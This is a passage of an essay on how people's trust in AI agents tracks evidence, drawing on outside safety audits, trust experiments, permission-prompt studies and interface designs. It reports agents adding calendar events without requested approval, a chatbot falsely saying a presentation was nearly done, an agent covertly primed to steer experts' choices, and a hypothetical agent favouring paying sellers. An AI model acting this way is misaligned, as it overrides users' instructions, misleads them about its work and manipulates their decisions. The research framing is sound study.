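Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and that researchers complained the programme fell short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. She said evaluators need those conversations to find out what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no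 standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

### What METR was not allowed to publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access matters and how little of the result may reach the public. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If METR is right, a user's record of an Anthropic model goes out of date sooner than it used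 to.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and its agreement allowed it to reveal that it had relied on redacted evidence. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

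Redactions had mattered much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR disclosed both times how much the redactions mattered, so readers could tell that they had to take more on trust in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the public report contained only the part of the case that METR was free to make. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all.

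Access to private data allowed METR to disagree with part of Anthropic's assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public disagreement in November, after he wrote in September, counts against the suspicion that it would only endorse what Anthropic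 claims. But the disagreement doesn't address his point about authority, since METR can report a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it.

For the user deciding about her internet contract, the larger gap is that these assessments mostly concern catastrophic risks and whether models evade control. Transluce's work on deception and manipulation comes closest to her concerns, but none of the projects described here is designed to test whether a personal agent favors sellers that pay its maker.

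A suitable test could still teach her more than years of groceries. Take again the 10% chance that her agent is strategic, and suppose an outside test exposes 60% of strategic agents and never accuses a loyal one. If her agent passes, the probability that it is strategic falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

If strategic agents recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test exposes only 30% of them. Passing it then lowers the probability that an agent is strategic only to 7.2%. Passing three independent tests that each exposed 60% of strategic agents would lower it below 1%, but the tests wouldn't be independent if the same agent could recognise all three.

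Nobody yet knows what percentage to put into this formula for the most serious risks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that outsiders can judge how much a passed test shows.

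## Does people's trust follow the record?

Evidence about an agent, whether from the user's own experience or an outside test, helps only if it changes what the user believes. Experiments that track people's beliefs about an AI after each result show that people usually revise their beliefs in the right direction, but often by too little. Data from real use are harder to interpret, because a user who has stopped checking an agent may have learned that it is reliable or may just be tired of checking.

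### Thirty answers from one AI

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults three kinds of task in random order: spotting grammar mistakes, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The same simulated AI assistant helped with all three. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

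Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The researchers used these replies to work out how firmly each person held their first estimate, and so how far it should move under Bayes' rule. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half that far (a ratio of 0.52).

Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. The AI then gets three of the next ten right. Her estimate should fall to (8 + 3)/20, or 55%. If she adjusts it only half as much as she should, it falls to 67.5%. She will then keep delegating when she should stop, if she delegates whenever her estimate is above 60%.

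Participants also carried impressions from one task to the next. For every ten points higher a participant's belief in the AI was at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was about three points higher. Part of this could come from people who give high numbers for everything. But what participants had seen the AI do must also have played a part, because the order of the tasks was random and the AI's accuracy on one task predicted their starting estimates on the next. Accuracy no longer predicted those estimates when the analysis also included participants' own impressions of the AI.

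Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. One system did all three tasks, and someone who knows nothing else about it can reasonably take good work on one as weak evidence about another. How much to carry over depends on how strongly an AI's abilities are correlated, which few users know. A user who has watched her agent write fifty good emails may at first trust it too much to read an electricity meter.

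People who were generally more willing to trust automation also gave higher first estimates, by about eight points for each additional point on a five-point scale of that willingness. People who knew more about AI tended to start out more optimistic too.

Participants sensibly delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in their own ability. They saw the correct answer after every question. Users of personal agents seldom get such clear feedback, so they may learn even more slowly.

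### Beliefs that stay put

An average of half the ideal rate could mean that everyone reacts weakly to every result, or that people ignore most results and react fully to a few. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis by the same three researchers of their data, supports the second explanation. Participants left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. Among the estimates that did change, the ratio of the change to the Bayesian step was 0.95, compared with 0.49 across all estimates.

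The second pattern therefore describes the reports better. But 0.95 probably overstates how well people respond, because it leaves out every case in which someone reacted too weakly to change their answer.

Someone may learn from an answer and still report the same estimate. Suppose a person gives her initial belief about the AI's accuracy as much weight as ten observed answers. If she has since seen nine answers and now puts its accuracy at 60%, a correct tenth answer should raise her estimate by (1 − 0.6)/20, or two percentage points. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider from 60 to 62.

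Rounding is a less convincing explanation for participants who never changed an estimate in any of the three tasks. Their estimates were off from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at the end of a task, while the other participants reduced their error from 30.5 points to 21.1. Those who never changed an estimate had not started much closer to the actual accuracy than the others, and the results they saw were just as surprising. Their knowledge of AI and general trust in automation did not clearly explain why their estimates stayed the same, though with only ten questions per task it is hard to classify anyone with confidence.

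Participants were more likely to change an estimate when a result differed more from what they expected. They also changed estimates slightly more often in the first three questions of a task (about 37% of the time) than later (29% to 33%). If people treat agents the same way, a user will probably notice if her agent suddenly fails at everything. But if an update lowers its success rate from 95% to 85%, most results will still be what she expects, so her opinion may not change.

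### When the agent ignores an instruction

People seem to react more strongly when an agent disregards their wishes. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 students and professionals to read four logs of an agent's work over a simulated week and imagine they were its user. The work was correct throughout, but the agent did not always follow the user's wishes about when to ask for approval.

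In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. On day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for her approval. On day 4, it adds one to a free evening without asking and tells her afterwards. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent disregarded the user's wishes after having respected them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In logs where the agent respected, then disregarded, then again respected the user's wishes, trust ended at 3.43, one point below its starting level of 4.43. Participants still rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate (4.71), so they had noticed the improvement.

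Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. This isn't necessarily a bias. Under the rule of succession, a user who starts with no idea whether an agent will respect her wishes should put the chance at 67% after it has done so once, 50% after it then commits a breach, and 60% after it complies again. Her estimate falls by more than it recovers, and it ends below 67% because the agent's record now includes a breach. Since nobody knows what probability a rating of 3.43 stands for, we can't tell from the experiment whether participants lowered their trust too much.

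Participants minded an agent acting without permission more than one asking too often. Some questions offered a choice between an agent that completed the work but handled approval wrongly and one that left the work incomplete but handled approval as the user wished. Participants chose the second agent 68.3% of the time when the user had asked to approve each action, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking.

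Developers who use AI models as stand-ins for users could easily miss this reaction. In a related test by Oh and colleagues, two AI judges' trust ratings depended mostly on how well agents did their tasks and much less on whether the agents respected users' wishes about approval.

The drop in trust looks large compared with the slow learning in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. People may learn little from a wrong answer when they already expect the AI to make mistakes, whereas seeing it break one instruction makes them doubt that it will follow the others. But the two experiments used different scales, and Oh and colleagues' participants only read about the breach. Someone who had used an AI for a hundred weeks without problems might forgive a breach more easily, or might not notice it.

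### More freedom with experience

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve each of its actions or let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one message from the user and the next), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

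Anthropic's interpretation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience, first checking each action before the agent takes it, and later letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, their trust is probably better calibrated than when they started, because they have stopped checking what the agent reliably gets right and focus on the rest. The agent had also improved. From August to December 2025, its success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

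The same figures could come from growing complacency. A user who is tired of prompts may turn them off and stop following what the agent does. She will then interrupt it more often even if she is less attentive, because she can no longer refuse an action at a prompt and the agent can go further in the wrong direction before she notices. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. About 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, while in 32% the user supplied missing information or corrected the agent.

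Suppose two people each watch 1,000 turns, 20 of which contain a serious mistake, and each interrupts 90 turns. One stops 16 of the mistakes, while the other interrupts more or less at random and stops two. Both would have the same 9% interruption rate in Anthropic's data. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which turns needed an interruption.

Some of the change may have causes other than learning. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may have wanted a different setting from the start but taken time to find it. People who disliked the agent may also have left long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Interruptions also increased, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

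Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, better supports the calibration reading. In a typical session, each message set off about five agent actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or greater expertise. If people handed over long stretches of work mainly out of carelessness, those who did so most would probably have worse results.

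This evidence is limited in three ways. First, after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value and the user's occupation, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top. Second, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session is going well and the agent needs less correction. Third, the analysis concerns knowledge of the task, not long experience with the agent.

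### The fiftieth prompt

People show clearer signs of complacency when they handle permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of prompts to allow a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

The contrast suggests that people read plans but approve prompts without reading them, though it doesn't prove it. If almost all the actions were harmless, approving 97% of them would be correct. A user can also reject a safe plan because she would rather do the work differently, and she has less reason to have such a preference about a command that lists files.

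To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

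A user who judges an agent accurately can still lose by delegating to it if she overestimates how many of its mistakes she will catch. In the earlier example of disputed bills, checking made delegation worthwhile only if the user caught more than about 58% of the mistakes. If she catches only 13.6%, she loses about 5.4 per bill, compared with 5 if she doesn't check at all.

The testers may have been less careful than people normally are, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a dangerous command could not have destroyed anything of theirs. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know that the prompts mattered. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue, if people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

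Anthropic also had an interest in a low detection rate, which made its plan to ask users for approval less often look safer. It published the figures to explain that plan. But even if people caught three times as many such commands when working with their own files, they would miss more than half.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. An instruction to stop asking remains in force after the user has forgotten it, so what the agent is allowed to do may reflect how much the user trusted it months ago.

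### Adopting the agent's opinion

The right answer to a dangerous command is to refuse it, but much of what people delegate involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, where people might be expected to follow their own judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the work while the expert still makes the important decisions.

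In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist worked with Claude Code and had to recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions not to falsify data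 and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know that the agent had been given a preference.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's preferences on the four decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

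When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have known that the agent influenced them, since someone who finds an argument convincing may well give it as her reason without saying where she heard it. But a manager who read only her explanation would not learn that another coin flip might have produced a different analysis.

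It is unclear whether the 86% figure reflects overtrust. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the usual measures of over-reliance don't apply. The specialists also had good reason to value the agent's help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without AI. The specialists may have extended their trust in its technical skill to matters of judgment, much as Biswas and colleagues' participants carried over impressions between tasks, but Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

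The danger is that a commission may determine what a personal agent prefers, and that the user may later remember the agent's choice as her own.

The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. An effect this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that expertise offers no protection is weaker. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with only 50 participants, all of them specialists, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

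People do not always defer to AI so readily. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers labelled social media posts before seeing an AI's suggestions. They then changed about 16% of their labels, but about 52% of the final labels still differed from the AI's. Even if every change was towards the AI's label, they deferred on only about a quarter of their initial disagreements. Committing to an answer first may have made them less likely to change it. But they saw only suggested labels, without an agent arguing for them, and many said they would have liked an explanation.

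Seeing an agent's reasons can also make people delegate more. All the researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026), who use agents for long projects, said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions served their research, and less when they could not. One had been "bit hard" by choices the agent made without telling him, and became less willing to give it long tasks. When the agent set out the options with reasons, another researcher still followed its top recommendation 80% of the time.

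### Using AI without trusting it

Few researchers have followed the same group of users for months. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. But participants' confidence that they could prove an answer correct declined on difficult and complex problems. On the hardest of four math problems, 47.8% of answers were right, and participants' belief in their solutions exceeded their performance by 34.6 percentage points.

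Reliance therefore seems to have grown faster than people's ability to check what they relied on. But the three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left partway through, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. AI use was also spreading quickly outside the university, so the increase in reliance may not reflect anything the participants learned about AI.

People may also keep using an AI for reasons that have little to do with its record. In an influential model by the psychologist Bonnie Muir, trust in a machine grows in stages as the machine repeatedly proves competent, and shrinks when it fails. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, found a different pattern among 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. They collected video diaries, interviewed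 people in their homes and offices, and watched them use AI.

Participants often described early enthusiasm, and later failures did little to reduce their use. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was almost finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student laughed off a made-up figure in some investment advice, saying it couldn't break his trust because he had never had any.

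Beacock and colleagues argue that such people weigh how much more capable the AI makes them feel against the possible consequences of an error, rather than deciding whether to trust it. This challenges Muir's account of why people use a machine, but it fits the distinction between trust and reliance. A user with a low enough delegation threshold can sensibly rely on a system she expects to fail quite often.

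People may also be less forgiving than the study suggests. It included only daily users, so it excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad failure. It took place in 2025, before agents were widespread, and a chatbot's mistake usually does no harm until someone acts on it. The business owner might have been less forgiving if an agent had sent the investors an unfinished presentation in her name.

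Her way of weighing gains against errors also works only if she judges the gains correctly, and Beacock and colleagues warn that some of them may be illusory. Suppose a failure does a user 40 units of harm and a success brings her 10 units of benefit, but the benefit feels like 40. She will delegate whenever she thinks the chance of success is above 50%, although the threshold should be 80%. She could therefore rely on the agent far too much even if her estimate of its success rate matched its record perfectly.

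## What can an agent and its interface do to correct trust?

People often revise their trust too little, approve prompts without reading them, and adopt an agent's arguments without noticing. Designers can try to correct this by changing what a user sees before a task, while the agent works, and after it fails. Ideally, her trust would fall where the agent is weak, for instance on disputed bills, and stay high on the routine bills it handles well. Many measures lower her trust in both kinds of work, and nearly all of them take her time or effort.

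### Stating limitations

The simplest step is to tell the user beforehand what the system does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 418 members of the British public. Participants saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's estimate of whether the lesion was a melanoma, a score for how familiar the picture was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the estimate. They rated how much they trusted each prediction.

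Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's work. Of three other groups, the first saw examples in which the AI was sure, the second saw examples in which it was unsure, and the third saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the AI's answer a lot.

The warning had no clear effect on overall trust in the system after the analysis controlled for differences such as people's general readiness to trust. The warned group rated individual predictions differently from the group that saw no examples, but only on some measures of calibration. The warning may not have caused even that difference, because the warned group had also seen two examples, and it did not differ clearly from the group that saw one example of each kind without the warning.

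Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned whether the AI had been right. The set of pictures people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction they received explained about 3%. But the set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which is weak support for Ventura and colleagues' suggestion that people noticed differences in quality between the sets. Even if everyone had trusted every prediction at 70%, people whose AI happened to be right 70% of the time would have looked well calibrated and the others would not.

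The warning also did little to help people decide which of the 15 predictions to doubt. A personal agent could give a more specific warning, for example that it gets only 70% of disputed bills right. Its user can recognise a disputed bill, so she would know when the warning applies.

### Showing uncertainty

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. Four hundred people answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered once on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often wrong.

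One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with the model's less certain words in red. A fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

All three changes made people less likely to adopt wrong advice on the logic questions, but people found the changed versions less helpful than the plain advice. Those who saw highlighting also thought the advice was less accurate, and their confidence rose more when they had wrongly relied on it than when they had decided well.

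One problem with highlighting may be that it measures how probable a word is rather than whether it is correct. Words turned dark red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and light red if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A model can split the probability between "pay" and "settle" when either is fine, and give a high probability to a wrong amount.

An agent could show uncertainty about a whole task or about a single step. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that this choice affects how much people rely on a model and how they check it. For example, a user who is told only that an agent is 80% sure of a payment knows that something may be wrong, but not what to look up. The agent could help her by saying that it is unsure which of two accounts the bill belongs to.

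An agent can give a range for outcomes that nobody can predict exactly. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 gig drivers in four American cities who used a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. One group saw a single figure for the week, and a second saw a figure for each day. A third saw a range from a bad outcome to a good one (the 10th to the 90th percentile). A fourth saw the same range with more cautious wording, about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average rather than what "you" would earn.

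Chen and colleagues expected the ranges to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible, but the ranges increased it. Daily figures and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. Some of this trust was deserved, since drivers said they had earned about what the tool predicted on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%. But every version used the same method of estimation, so the study didn't test whether a range would have lowered trust in a bad method. Each version also had only about 13 drivers, and 18 of the 51 dropped out before the seven days ended.

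A range can also help a user tell whether a low result is bad luck or a reason to doubt the tool. Drivers trusted the tool less when they felt they had earned less than it estimated, but even an accurate average will often be higher than a day's earnings. Suppose the range is accurate and a driver's earnings fall below it on one day in ten, independently of other days. The driver then has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of at least one such day in a week, so a single one is weak evidence against the tool. Three or more in a week would happen less than 3% of the time and would be a good reason to doubt it.

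Uncertainty displays can be wrong, as when an agent that claims to be 95% sure succeeds 70% of the time. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), telling people about such a mismatch helped them recognise it. But when the AI was overconfident, their average trust in its overall capability also fell, from 5.22 to 4.21. They may have been right to conclude that an AI that misjudges itself is less capable, but a user could also reject good work because the AI's stated confidence was badly scaled. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) treats as an open question whether uncertainty displays calibrate people's reliance or just lead them to trust the AI's stated uncertainty too much instead of its answers.

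### Reviewing plans and approving steps

An agent can show the user its plan before it starts a task, or ask her to approve each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tests both with an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The 248 participants supervised six everyday tasks in a simulation, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some neither.

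Neither kind of involvement improved calibration. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that had earned top marks or distrusted one that had not. Only about half of the judgments in each group met this standard. Among participants who could not change anything, average trust was 87% for the three correct plans and 86% for the three flawed ones.

This standard is somewhat harsh. The plan for paying off a credit card was flawed, but the agent still completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded only 6% of the time without help. Users could not have seen that mistake in the plan. Having users approve each action helped more, raising the success rate to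 about 23%, but most people still let the wrong trip through.

Letting participants edit a plan before the agent carried it out on its own helped with some plans and hurt others. The original currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent skipped one of them and always failed. Letting participants edit it raised the success rate to 10%. The alarm plan was already correct, and letting participants edit it reduced the success rate from 95% to 75%.

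Let q be the share of an agent's plans that would work unedited. If editing repairs a share r of the faulty plans and spoils a share s of the working ones, it improves results only when (1 − q)r > qs, or

q < r / (r + s)

If editing fixes 10% of the failing plans (r) and spoils 20% of the working ones (s), as these two tasks roughly suggest, it helps only when fewer than a third of the plans would have worked unedited. The alarm task was an extreme case, since editing did much less harm to the flight booking. But even if editing spoiled only 5% of the working plans, it would make results worse once more than two thirds of the plans worked unedited. Editing by someone who can't tell good plans from bad ones is therefore more likely to make results worse as agents improve.

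The experiment may understate the value of plan review, though, because participants carried out tasks someone else had written. A user planning her own trip knows she hates early flights, and reviewing the agent's plan gives her a chance to say so.

Reviewing also takes effort. Taking part in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and taking part in execution increased effort. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes, and they paid people who did both for an extra ten.

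### Previews and permissions

A preview shows the user exactly what an agent is about to do. For an email, it would include the recipient and the full text, and for a purchase, the price, the seller and whether the user can return the item. A user who had told her agent to send an email could read it and change her mind before it was sent, which the students who felt delegation regret could not do.

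A preview works only if the user reads it, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment grew less attentive as they saw more prompts. An agent should therefore save its previews for actions that are hard to undo. If it also asks before opening each file, the user is more likely to approve one of those actions without reading the preview.

Sometimes the agent can make an action reversible instead. Suppose the user gains 10 from a good email and loses 40 from a badly written one, so that her delegation threshold is 80%. If the agent holds each email for an hour, and she reliably catches the bad ones in that time and loses only 5 on each, the threshold falls to 5/15, or 33%. The delay reduces how much trust she needs to delegate, though it doesn't make her trust more accurate.

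Permissions let a user set different rules for different actions. SideCar's *Agent Mode* describes a coding agent that lets users set its autonomy separately for reading files, changing them and taking destructive actions. Such settings suit trust with high functional specificity. A user can let an agent read her calendar freely without deciding whether she trusts the agent in general.

These technical categories don't always match what users care about. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one agent went beyond its authority just by reading a private finance file. Drafting a reply and sending it might both count as writing, although only sending affects someone else. For a personal agent, more useful categories might be based on whether an action can be undone, whether other people will see it, what it costs and whose data it uses.

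If a bank or an app enforces a limit, the user doesn't need to rely as much on the agent's integrity. But the limit has to cover the ways around it. A $50 cap on each payment, for example, would let an agent split a $90 order into two payments, which a $50 weekly cap would prevent. The interface could also show the user how often the agent had tried to exceed a limit, which would reveal some of the behavior that strict controls normally hide.

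### Choices the agent made unasked

Users can't specify everything in advance, so an agent has to fill in the gaps. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price, and the teacher confirms it on the website before telling the agent to buy. At the entrance, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent wrongly assumed that all the children lived in the state.

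Many agents let users inspect a trace, a record of the steps they took. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a good trace should let people find errors accurately and without needless effort, but explanations of an AI's behaviour often fail to improve understanding or reliance. The teacher's trace could have been entirely accurate without mentioning that residents pay less.

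Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched their agents to catch mistakes, but most found the traces hard to follow. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, then built a side panel called Sidecar (unrelated to the coding agent above). While the main agent works, Sidecar lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified and suggests other directions to explore. The user can discuss them with a second assistant, which cannot change the work.

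Sixteen people made short videos or simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without it. These are their median ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Made progress while waiting | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt their attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
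| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Several participants noticed gaps in their own instructions. One said the panel had revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". But which decisions the panel should show depends on the user. A designer with no coding background did not find questions about an algorithm useful, and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing.

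Pu and colleagues measured engagement, not whether people corrected more of the agent's bad decisions or kept more of its good ones. Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar's panel than to the code the agent was writing. If Sidecar failed to list an important decision, participants might have been less likely to notice that decision than they would have been without the panel.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how far people deferred to an agent. They asked 48 people with some knowledge of statistics to estimate a relationship in a dataset, showed them analyses described as AI-generated, and then asked for a new estimate. Each dataset had nine defensible analyses with different results. In one condition, participants saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. In the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine, with a grid showing the choices behind each.

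The researchers measured deference by the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed result − initial estimate)

The weight that someone gives a result is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. Seeing alternatives lowered the weight that people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on average. For example, someone who starts with an estimate of 10 and sees a result of 50 might give it a weight of 0.7 and move to 38. With a weight of 0.42, they would move only to about 27.

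People seldom thought of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 suggested a specific different variable or model, and ten more suggested one in general terms. The specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study mostly took the option their agent argued for, and they might also have benefited from seeing what the other option produced.

The comparison favours the grid because the single analysis was always extreme. An agent that chose a typical analysis would mislead people less. Participants who saw several results also remained almost as certain of their own estimates as before, even though the results disagreed. One participant picked the analysis that best matched what they already believed.

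Participants who saw alternatives spent about 138 seconds longer on the results. They rated the task 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale and the presentation 0.41 points more demanding. Still, two thirds preferred the grid. Showing nine analyses rather than three may have reduced deference a little further and required more effort, but there were too few participants to be sure.

A teacher spending hundreds of dollars on tickets would probably accept an extra two minutes, but someone ordering printer paper would not. The display also works only if the agent lists the alternatives that matter. An agent that favours sellers who pay its maker could leave out the cheapest internet contract and still show the user many other options.

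### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, an agent or its maker can try to restore trust by apologising, denying responsibility, explaining what happened or changing its behaviour. The best-known experiments on apologies and denials tested trust in people rather than AI agents. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose.

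One explanation is that people draw different conclusions from failures of competence and failures of integrity. Even a skilled accountant makes mistakes, so admitting one does limited damage to her reputation, and the apology suggests that she will learn from it. But people expect an honest accountant never to cheat, so admitting that she did may convince them she is dishonest.

Robots don't seem to benefit from denial in the same way. In *"I Don't Believe You"* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a robot broke a promise to a human player in a competitive game. People were more likely to retaliate when the breach concerned integrity and the robot denied responsibility. *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot that failed repeatedly. None fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness,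 and denials worked worst.

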